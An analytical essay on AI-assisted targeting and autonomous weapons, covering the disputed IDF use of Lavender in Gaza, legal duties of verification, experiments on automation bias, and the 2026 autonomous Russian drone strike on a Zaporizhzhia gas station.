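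The IDF contests the film in detail. It says there is no evidence for the gravest allegation and that nobody can independently verify the witness's service or role, according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026). By 1 October, the military had also denied that it let AI select targets or ignored the outcomes of strikes, Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* presents the opposite case to the film's, that the army uses AI to assess and reduce collateral damage.

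Official inquiries have not resolved the matter. i24NEWS's *IDF investigates 5 incidents in which civilians were killed during Gaza war* (2026) reports that the IDF's fact-finding mechanism had reviewed about 150 "exceptional operational incidents" by August 2026. The air force and other units had already struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. Investigators who start from exceptional incidents are unlikely to discover how often a routine approval put the wrong man on a list. To find out, they would need to take a random sample of past strikes and establish who died in them.

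RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence suggests the IDF uses AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders can't fully check the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. If those systems log each approval, the IDF could show how long analysts spent on each suggested name and how many they rejected. For now, it seems likely that the IDF used machine learning to suggest people as targets. It is plausible but unproven that many officers barely checked the suggestions in the first weeks.

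### Precautions that don't depend on the operator

The argument about the 20 seconds concerns the last person to look at a name. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Israel Law Review, 2025), Wolf examines what the duty to verify requires before that stage. Because the duty exists to stop attackers from hitting civilians by mistake, Wolf argues that it applies at every stage where such a mistake can arise. Wolf uses the reported systems as an illustration without assuming that the reports are accurate. The table applies this analysis to Gaza.

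| Stage | Reported use in Gaza | Precaution that commanders and engineers can take |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which kinds of people are lawful targets | Operatives of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad | Define the class by law, and keep everyone outside it out of the training examples |
| Choose a method for sorting people | Software proposes and an officer confirms | Compare its error rate with that of analysts working without it |
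| Choose the features and the threshold | Chat groups, changes of phone and address, a score of 1 to 100 | Measure how often the combination marks civilians, and set the threshold accordingly |
| Sort the people | Lavender scores residents | Test for software faults and for bias in the data |
| Identify and locate the person | Where's Daddy? gives an alert | Require evidence that he, and not just his phone, is there |

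The features need the most attention. Wolf distinguishes legally determinative features, which make someone a lawful target, from proxy features, which only tend to accompany them. Carrying ammunition for an armed group is determinative, while a uniform is a proxy, though usually an excellent one. Changing phones is a weak proxy, and software has to combine many weak proxies to get a useful result. In Wolf's example, someone who shows all ten proxies in a set has a 90 percent probability of being a militant, but someone who shows nine may have a probability of only 75 or 80 percent.

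Proxies also lose their value when circumstances change. Suppose that before the war 20 percent of militants moved house often, but only two percent of civilians did. Frequent moves would then be ten times as common among militants, and would be evidence that someone was a militant. After the evacuation order, perhaps 90 percent of both groups were moving, so another change of address would no longer help distinguish them. A system that had learned from peacetime data would still raise the score of anyone who moved often, so testing it only once, before the war, would not be enough.

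Wolf's first precaution is to establish the rate of false positives, here the share of people marked as militants who are not militants. The reported rate of ten percent suggests that somebody had at least estimated it. Commanders who know the rate can judge whether the method is acceptable at all and whether an improvement is worthwhile. Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or targets that escape. Halving the rate brings a large benefit if two in ten of the people marked are civilians, but if only one in a hundred are, the benefit is much smaller and may not justify a long delay.

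That is right for a single name, but the length of the list matters too. At an error rate of one percent, a list of 37,000 people would include 370 by mistake, and halving the rate would remove 185 of them. At the reported ten percent, there would be about 3,700 errors, and halving the rate would remove 1,850. An army that uses software to produce many more targets has to accept greater burdens to improve accuracy, because each improvement prevents more errors on a longer list.

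Choosing the threshold is harder. In another of Wolf's examples, a person who matches every feature has a 99 percent chance of being a militant, but only half of all militants match every feature. Suppose there are 10,000 militants. Requiring a full match would find 5,000 of them and mark about 50 civilians. A looser threshold might find 8,000 militants and mark about 890 civilians. Civilians would then make up ten percent of everyone marked, which a commander might consider tolerable, but about 22 percent of the people added by loosening the threshold. A commander who looks only at the overall error rate won't notice this, and a staff that has run out of targets can add thousands more by lowering the threshold.

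Locating a person is a separate task from deciding whether he is a fighter, though Wolf observes that existing targeting procedures don't clearly distinguish the two. A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform classifies and locates him at the same moment. With Lavender and Where's Daddy?, the two steps happen far apart, and each adds its own errors. If the classification were right 90 percent of the time and the location alert 95 percent, and their errors were independent, both would be right about 86 percent of the time, and roughly one strike in seven would be aimed at the wrong person or place. Human Rights Watch considers phone location too inaccurate to support a strike by itself, partly because people in a war zone often change phones or numbers.

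Striking a man at home rather than elsewhere also seems to increase civilian harm, which the law requires attackers to minimise. Wolf treats this as a matter for the rule on means and methods, not the rule on verification, but the two are connected in practice. If the man is not a militant, killing him brings no military advantage, so no deaths among his family can be proportionate.

Software can enforce some of these precautions. It could block names based on intelligence older than a set number of days, or prevent approval until an analyst has opened the sources. It could also mix in names that the staff already know to be civilian, and report how many of them the reviewers approve. These measures would not guarantee good judgement, but they would hinder careless approval and make it easier to detect. The analysts in Kabul erred without using an algorithm, and Wolf sees no intrinsic reason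 why a system of this kind must make more mistakes than people do.

### When a recommendation becomes the decision

Drawing on reported Israeli practice, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision support systems now help identify, select and nominate targets, and may leave people with little meaningful involvement in choices that matter legally. They dispute the view, common among lawyers who concentrate on autonomous weapons, that these systems are harmless because a person still decides.

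Comparing the approved list with the one the software produced helps show whether a reviewer is really deciding. Wolf describes two ways a reviewer can catch a mistake, which are to judge whether the result is plausible given the data the software used, and to apply a test the software hasn't applied. Checking that the target is male is a test of the second kind, but a poor one. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and five of those 100 are women. The reviewer removes the five women and approves the other 995 people, including 95 marked wrongly. He has checked only that they are men, so the software's score and the threshold alone determined which men were treated as militants.

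People still made the decision. An officer set the threshold, and somebody with authority allowed others to adopt the list without examining the intelligence. In Abraham's account, these people decided about thousands of targets at once, before anyone had looked at any of the names. Article 57 places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide upon an attack, so it must apply to them as well as to the officer with 20 seconds. They also had more time than he did and were in a better position to learn the error rate.

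The IDF would object that its commanders and other professionals examine the target after the intelligence officers have finished, but further approvals reduce the risk of error only if somebody brings new evidence or re-examines the old. A lawyer who receives a file in which a man is already labelled a Hamas operative can check whether such operatives are lawful targets, but not whether the man is an operative. In Minab, too, at least two organisations handled the target, and the second apparently relied on the data of the first.

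Having a person in the process proves little about whether a target is lawful, as a comparison with the radar-hunting Harpy shows. Of the two systems, lawyers would call only the Harpy an autonomous weapon. Its operator doesn't examine the particular radar it will hit, while the officer in Abraham's account saw every name. Yet the Harpy's operator may have much better grounds for believing that the target is lawful, because radar emissions are strong evidence of a radar, while membership of a chat group is weak evidence that someone is a fighter.

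In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender to violate international humanitarian law. That conclusion is convincing for the use Abraham's sources describe. An attacker who knows one name in ten is wrong and could check the names but doesn't has not done everything feasible. The conclusion wouldn't hold for a database that an analyst consults at the start of a proper investigation, which is what the IDF says it has.

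### Who chose the pace

The usual excuse for a short review is lack of time. According to The Conversation, one officer thought it was not at all feasible for people to review every target the software generated. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks among states in June, argues that an army can't create the time pressure and then use it as an excuse. If commanders chose a method that left less time for verification, the precautions they skipped were still feasible. The ICRC takes the same view of weapons that act too fast for anyone to intervene. Human Rights Watch wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have agreed on safeguards.

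The argument needs one qualification, because the enemy's actions sometimes force a quick decision, as when a truck is about to fire a rocket. An army under attack in October 2023 had some targets like that, but a junior operative asleep at home isn't one. The alert that he has arrived may require a quick response, but the evidence that he belongs to an armed group could have been checked days before. His case looks more like deliberate targeting than like the truck leaving the orchard.

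The excuse also looks weak given how long proper checks would have taken. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five ordinary working weeks. At half an hour each, the work would take 18,500 hours. If the targeting directorate could have assigned 300 analysts for ten hours a day, they would have finished in just over six days. The analysts had other work, and some cases would have needed far more than half an hour. Even so, properly checking every name would have delayed the strikes by only weeks, and the army could have started with the people it considered most dangerous.

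Defenders of the software reply that its speed can leave more time for verification. The IDF argues that technology organises the information so that people can concentrate on assessing and verifying it. This is a strong point. If an analyst used to spend six hours collecting a man's records and two hours reading them, and software now collects them in a minute, the analyst can read for four hours and still finish in about half the time. Geairon's *Deciding under algorithms* adds that such tools can reveal civilian harm that commanders would otherwise have missed, for example by modelling how the loss of an electrical substation would affect a hospital's power and water. Geairon thinks this raises the standard of diligence, because commanders can foresee more.

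Whether the saved hours go into checking depends on what commanders ask for. In his exchange with Halevi, Netanyahu wanted more strikes, and he reportedly said that he didn't care about targets and told Halevi to bring down buildings. The bombing might therefore have been heavy without any software, which makes it hard to prove Ben Daniel's claim that the army couldn't have killed on such a scale without AI. The essay is sounder on the law, which examines attacks one at a time. An officer can find each of 15,000 strikes acceptable on the file in front of him while nobody asks how many of the files are wrong. Constant care applies to the whole operation, so somebody has to ask that, and to slow the production of targets when the staff can no longer check them.

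## Experiments on people who check a machine's advice

A staff that produces fewer targets can spend longer checking each one, but that won't help if people tend to agree with whatever the software recommends. The human approval that Israeli and American officials point to preserves due care only if the person would withhold it when the machine is wrong. Psychologists and political scientists have begun to test whether people reject a machine's mistakes, mostly by deliberately giving them bad advice and counting how often they follow it.

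### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 students to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, the student saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each for about two thirds of a second. A tick over a building meant enemies and a wavy line meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with the answer. The student then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

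The researchers had shown the students pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes. It wasn't actually analysing the photographs, and it disagreed in half of the rounds whether or not the student was right.

The students' first answers were right 72 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54 percent, little better than chance. In a second experiment, 423 American adults, tested online, changed their answer in 67 percent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answer 68 percent of the time when the humanoid disagreed and 65 percent of the time when the disagreement came from a machine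 that displayed its answer in a text box.

Deferring to the robot was more reasonable than it looks from the results. When the photograph reappeared, it held no clue to the answer, so participants had only a brief memory to weigh against the robot's opinion. If a student is right 72 percent of the time and thinks the robot is right 90 percent of the time, he should expect the robot to be right in about 78 percent of their disagreements, so he should switch. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own 2.9. But nobody told them which answers had been correct, so they couldn't discover that the robot was guessing. An officer who approves targets may be in the same position, since the video of a strike often doesn't show who was in the building.

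The robot's agreement also misled people. When it agreed, they almost never changed their answer, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though the agreement was just as random. A commander who considers both the software's confidence rating and the analyst's confidence may therefore be counting the software's output twice.

In one mildly reassuring result, people were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they were reluctant to kill even in a simulation.

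### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a guide to its distinguishing features. An adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

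People changed 23 percent of their answers. Advice that is right half the time will contradict about half of all first answers, so if people rarely switched when the advice agreed with them, they switched in roughly 45 percent of disagreements. That is a little below the students' rate.

The predicted rate of switching to the AI's answer was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 percent for those with a little more, and dropped to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The differences are modest, and a person who switched wasn't necessarily misled, because half of the advice was right. Switching was also less common among people who had got every practice round right (18 percent) than among those who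 had got none right (more than 25 percent).

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9.0 percent. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

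Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. They call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to discard a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. The figure probably overstates the distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 percent of them, which should give about 519 rounds with advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI only confirmed a correct first answer and the cadet had nothing to change.

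The authors think West Point's training in military decisions and AI may explain why the cadets did better, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 percent, which is close to guessing. The statistical model adjusts for this, but the study had no comparison group of cadets without the training. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

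The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) as when told that it was still in testing (4.6 percent). That was sensible given what the researchers had told them, but the supposedly well-tested adviser was right no more often than the other. Officers who use targeting software usually depend on such descriptions too.

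### When the evidence is on the screen

People who can see a target clearly may ignore the software's advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets operate a simulated remote gun. The cadets watched filmed scenes of about 20 seconds in which a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone approached friendly troops, and they had to decide whether to shoot. Some scenes had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

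The labels did not detectably improve or worsen the cadets' decisions. With 12 clips per cadet, the experiment covered fewer than a thousand decisions, so it could have missed a small effect. But the result counts against the common assumption that soldiers will always give weight to the software's output.

Wrong advice misled a group of radiologists even though they looked at the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the inexperienced ones rated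 only 20 percent correctly and the very experienced ones 46 percent. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias towards a state-of-the-art language model even when it was wrong.

The most likely reason the cadets and the radiologists differed is that the cadets' images were clearer. A man aiming a rifle is fairly easy to recognise, while a shadow on a mammogram can be ambiguous even to a specialist. The long object under the tarpaulin on the flatbed truck is more like the shadow, because it is also hard to identify.

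In the most realistic of these experiments, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), 36 trained, active-duty service members searched sonar images of the sea floor for threatening objects during more than 24 hours without sleep. Software circled suspected objects, with about as many false alarms as the systems the military uses. Depending on the session, the searchers accepted 21 to 27 percent of the false cues and rejected 17 to 22 percent of the valid ones. When rested, they found about the same share of the main targets with the software (79.4 percent) as without it (78.7 percent).

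Tiredness didn't reduce the share of targets participants found, but it did make their confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. By the next morning they felt surer of their false alarms than they had when rested. Everyone had the software in the late sessions, so the experiment can't show whether the software kept tired people from doing worse.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision support system, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. The researchers found no automation bias but caution that this is a single study. The experiment appears to be the one in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a detailed replica of a military targeting system. According to an abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military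 Support* (2026), apparently from the same work, trust varies with people's predispositions, the perceived stakes and the information on the screen.

However, a person can distrust software in general and still approve the wrong strike, so willingness to approve doesn't measure accuracy. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed more senior officers, students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, about their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Their attitudes also don't show how many errors they would catch.

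### What the tasks leave out

The participants in most of these experiments were students, cadets or members of the public, and their decisions could not kill anyone. Real stakes might make people check more carefully, but stress can make them reject good advice. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it. Accepting bad advice has also killed people. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In both, a Patriot air-defence battery's automated identification failed, and its operators were used to relying on the automatic settings.

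The tasks are also much simpler than an officer's. Participants in the experiment could identify an aircraft from its wings and tail alone, whereas an officer looking at the flatbed has to judge whether an army is using it. The participants mostly worked alone. A lawyer or a second analyst might have caught some of their mistakes, or might have led them to check less carefully. The researchers needed tasks with known answers so that they could count errors. They couldn't have scored judgements of proportionality this way, because even experts disagree about them.

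### Ways to reduce over-trust

A common proposal is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that this helped trainee teachers in a randomised experiment. But people in the drone and aircraft experiments also answered first, and many still deferred to the machine. Deciding first probably works best when a person has evidence to go back to after hearing a different opinion. Because their participants answered first, the drone and aircraft experiments may also underestimate over-trust in an office where every file arrives with the software's assessment already on it, as the names in Gaza reportedly did.

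Warnings have had mixed results, and people can't tell from a general warning which recommendation to doubt. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with the help of an AI that was consistently wrong about some of them, and then worked without it. People in such experiments tend to keep making the AI's mistakes after they stop using it, and a warning reduced this. But the students trusted their robot even though it had warned them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

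Showing people how far to trust a system should be more useful, but the measured effects are small or ambiguous. In the nine-country survey, presenting the AI as well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. In the experiment Carnegie describes, more detailed information removed the gap between the human officers and the software. That is an improvement if the details helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones, but not if they only persuaded people to approve more strikes.

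None of these experiments isolated the effect of extra time. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants switched to the AI's answer more often, by about 3.5 percentage points, but those rounds both shortened the time and hid more of the aircraft. The students with the robot could look at the last photograph for as long as they liked, but this didn't help them because the photograph contained nothing to find. Extra time would also not help an officer who spent half an hour on a name without opening the intelligence behind it. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers in Gaza had only seconds for each decision were probably wrong.

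Training has the largest measured difference in its favour. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, although other differences between the groups may explain part of that gap. Holbrook and colleagues suggest showing the machine's opinion only when the user asks for it. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think harder reduced over-trust. The benefit may not be as large for a tired targeting officer.

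### How many errors a review removes

A person and a machine can do better together than either does alone if they make different mistakes. Suppose the software would mistake one farmer's truck in ten for a launcher, and an analyst working alone would mistake one in five. If their errors are unrelated and a strike requires both to agree, only one farmer's truck in fifty would be mistaken for a launcher by both, but that rises to one in ten if the analyst always agrees with the software.

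There is some evidence of such gains. The sonographers' review mentions a pathology assistant that improved readers' overall performance, though it led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. In the aircraft experiment, some people had done badly in practice and had little confidence in themselves. Of the changes this group made on the AI's advice, nearly 70 percent were improvements among those who knew the most about AI, compared with only about half among those who knew little.

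It is harder to show that a military team does better than its software would alone. In the drone and aircraft experiments, the machine's advice was designed to be right only about half the time, and the accuracy of the sonar software is secret.

The error rates from the radiologists and the sonar searchers can still give a rough idea of what a review achieves. For the earlier list of 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, each misread mammogram can stand for a wrong decision about one nomination.

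| Who reviews the list | Correct nominations approved | Wrong nominations approved | Share of the approved list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Someone who errs like the inexperienced radiologists | 717 | 80 | 10% |
| Someone who errs like the very experienced radiologists | 741 | 55 | 7% |
| Someone who errs like the sonar searchers, averaged over their sessions | 725 | 24 | 3% |

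The reviewer in the second row rejects about 200 nominations, yet the approved list contains the same proportion of errors as before. An army therefore can't prove that its reviews work by reporting how many targets its analysts rejected. It also has to know how many of those were errors. A reviewer with the sonar searchers' rates would remove about three quarters of the errors but would also reject 175 lawful targets. In most attacks, due care can require accepting that loss.

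Trained people with something to check can catch most wrong advice, so the newest evidence doesn't support the claim that people inevitably approve whatever a machine recommends. But even the sonar searchers' rates would leave 24 wrong targets on the list, and a reviewer might do worse with better software. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If only one nomination in a hundred is wrong, an analyst may approve files for hours without meeting an error, and has less and less reason to expect one.

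Fewer people may also be checking the targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand. The comparison covers speed and staffing, not how many civilians were on either list. If all twenty start from the software's recommendations, the army has lost many people who might have made different mistakes.

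## Zaporizhzhia 2026: a drone that chose its own aim point

With an autonomous weapon, nobody reviews the final choice of target. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone with no link to an operator flew towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. People had chosen the gas station, and onboard software was supposed to choose what to hit there. The drone crashed into a wall on the way, and the explosion killed three civilians.

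### What the wreckage shows

The first reports didn't mention AI. Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* relays the regional governor's statement from that day, which listed two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three. The Russian news outlet The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

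The New York Times described the drone's guidance seven weeks later in Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Ukrainian officers and drone experts told the paper that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once it was close, its software would pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It was one of about six drones flying together, and none was transmitting radio signals.

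The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft with a declared range of up to 40 kilometres. The ordinary version has a radio link to an operator. The wrecks that Ukrainian investigators examined in Zaporizhzhia had a camera and a small computer but no antenna. The computer was a Jetson Orin, which the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from reporters' photographs. The computer's memory wasn't encrypted, and investigators say they found images of the terrain, which let the drone navigate by landmarks, and code that showed what kinds of object it was trained to recognise and attack.

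The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering by radio, but a drone without an antenna could also be flying to stored coordinates. The computer isn't conclusive either, since Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile. Air defence commanders at first only surmised from these two facts that the drones were autonomous. The target code is much stronger evidence of autonomy, because a drone that only flies to stored coordinates doesn't need to recognise a propane tank.

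There is good evidence that the Russians built the drone to choose its own aim point, but what it did in its last seconds is less clear. The published accounts mention no log or video of what its software had recognised, and it may have hit the wall before it found a tank. Officials are therefore guessing when they name the aim point it chose.

It is also unclear which wreck supplied the evidence. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone doesn't appear in the Times article, whose reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode. The Insider places the computers in the wreckage of other drones, while Tom's Hardware says that investigators recovered one from this attack too. Kramer also refers to debris from this attack and others. All the investigators work for one side in the war, though Nvidia's confirmation and the reporters' inspection support part of their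 account.

The attack also fits a pattern. Three days earlier Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had announced that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia "en masse" (Levytska, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, 2026). In an earlier post he had said that full autonomy might come soon, so he too was partly inferring from hardware what the drones could do.

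### Who did what

If the Ukrainian account is right, people and software divided the six targeting steps roughly as follows.

| Step | What people did | What the machine did |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Chose gas stations as a kind of site, and this one in particular | Nothing |
| Fix | Supplied the station's location and images of the terrain | Was to recognise a propane tank once it got there |
| Track | Could not watch through the drone's camera | Compared its view with the stored images to stay on course |
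| Target | Chose the weapon and the hour, and accepted the danger to anyone nearby | Was to choose the exact aim point |
| Engage | Launched the drone and could not call it back | Flew the attack and hit a wall |
| Assess | Needed some other source, such as news reports | Sent nothing back |

Choosing the site was a human failure of care, and the most serious one. Local officials told Kramer that Russia had been trying out these drones on pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, and on military recruitment centres. A recruitment centre can be a military objective, but a gas station is a civilian object unless an army uses it, for example to fuel its vehicles. None of the accounts mentions military use of this one. If there was none, the attack broke the rule of distinction before the drone took off, and better software could not have made it lawful. If the drone had cleared the building and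 found its target, it would have detonated beside propane tanks in a city in the afternoon, which might well have killed more people.

The drone made the navigation error, but the apartment building was already there when people loaded the terrain images, and they could have planned a higher or different route. Russia had been testing the drones in the city only since May. An army that is still testing whether a drone can avoid buildings knows that the drone may hit one, so flying it with explosives over people's homes is reckless in Schwenkenbecher's sense.

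The drone's lack of response to bystanders is harder to classify. Kramer notes that such systems can learn to recognise people, as well as rivers and military trucks. The accounts of the Molniya's code mention targets to attack, but nothing it could detect that would stop an attack. If its designers never trained it to look for people, it makes little sense to say that it overlooked them. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, calls it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If he is right, people chose the objects it would react to long before the flight, when they trained it in a simulator.

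The third failure came from having no radio link. An operator watching through an ordinary Molniya's camera might have seen the building, or the people below it, in time to turn the drone away. Nobody could cancel the autonomous version's attack after launch. Its designers had reasons to leave out the link, since Ukraine jams radio links and both sides hunt drone pilots. The detectors that warn people on the ground also rely on picking up a drone's radio signals, which is why Beskrestnov told Ukrainians that a detector "no longer saves you" from the autonomous version.

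These reasons don't show that the attackers had to give up the ability to cancel. In July Beskrestnov said that Russia was already testing a Molniya connected to its operator by a glass fibre, as Euromaidan Press reported in *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Such a drone emits no radio signal and can't be jammed, but its operator can still watch its video and cancel the attack. The fibre version occupies a pilot throughout the flight and may have a shorter range. But a military that has a usable fibre version can't blame jamming alone for its inability to cancel an attack.

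However, a link might not have saved anyone here. The Ukrainian outlet Texty reports in *Everything is working fine* that Russian FPV drones, which a pilot normally flies by watching live video, began reaching the city in early June, and that Russia was hitting public transport, homes and gas stations. If the pilots could see what they were attacking, that evidently didn't protect the people below, since a link is useful only to an attacker who is looking for reasons to stop.

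Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This understates their choice, because they also picked one gas station and a time of day. The essay is right that a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably and out of sight would be hard to prosecute, because international criminal law requires intent. But a commander who knowingly sends a drone to attack a civilian gas station intends to attack a civilian object, whether or not he wants the customers to die.

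### When a pilot has already picked the target

Before these drones appeared, Russia and Ukraine mostly used AI for the "last mile" of an attack. A remote pilot selects the target, and software then steers the drone into it, even if the signal fails on the way down. The news site WhoWhatWhy describes a Ukrainian test in which the operator locked onto an old Lada, a marker on the screen turned from green to red, and the drone dived at the car by itself. Just before impact, the operator took back control and aborted the attack to save the car for the next test.

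Like the early Switchblade, such a drone isn't autonomous under the ICRC's definition, because a person selected the target. But if the link fails during the dive, a child who walks up to the car is in as much danger as she would be from an autonomous weapon.

The two cases differ in how long the weapon flies after a person last looked. In the Lada test, an employee suggested diving from 200 metres, which takes ten seconds at an assumed 20 metres a second. If a Molniya flies at 100 kilometres an hour, also an assumption, it needs 24 minutes to cover its full 40 kilometres. Customers at a gas station come and go several times over in that time. In Zaporizhzhia, if a person looked at all, they last looked at the site, not at the particular object the drone would strike.

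A Ukrainian test near Bakhmut left even more to the machine. In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a trial two years earlier with ten small drones. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, they were to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to what the company called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The drones sent back no video, and nobody could contact them. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, at least two soldiers died.

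This account depends on Kokhanovskyy, whose company has a commercial interest in what its drones can do. He says the company has not repeated the trial. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the account and officially fields no weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. Ukraine has since tested systems that choose their own targets in Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov.

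In one respect the Bakhmut attack is easier to defend than the one in Zaporizhzhia, because enemy soldiers at the front are lawful targets and a gas station in a city usually isn't. But a soldier, unlike a propane tank, can gain legal protection in a second by surrendering or being wounded. If the drones really killed everything they found, they would have killed wounded men, medics, soldiers with their hands up, and any farmer who had stayed behind, all of whom the law protects. Even if everyone who died was a fighting soldier, this would have been partly luck, because nobody had seen them when the drones took off and the drones apparently weren't looking for signs of surrender.

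Small Wars Journal warns that such weapons may leave little evidence for checking an attack, because there is no operator's log or video. That seems right for Bakhmut. Zaporizhzhia is a partial exception, because the investigators could read the terrain images and target types in the computer's memory. These show what people decided before launch, which is the evidence an inquiry into their care would most need. Investigators can't count on finding it, though. The autonomous Molniya that Ukraine shot down a few days after the strike had a circuit that would blow it up if someone opened the top cover, and encrypting the memory next time would take very little effort.

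### Judging every strike before launch

If nobody can check the target after launch, users must take all the necessary care beforehand. The ICRC bases its main argument about autonomous weapons on this point. The person who activates such a weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, but the law applies to each strike. The user must therefore assess in advance every strike that might follow, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The assessment must cover changes the user could reasonably foresee between activation and impact. The ICRC concludes that a person can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

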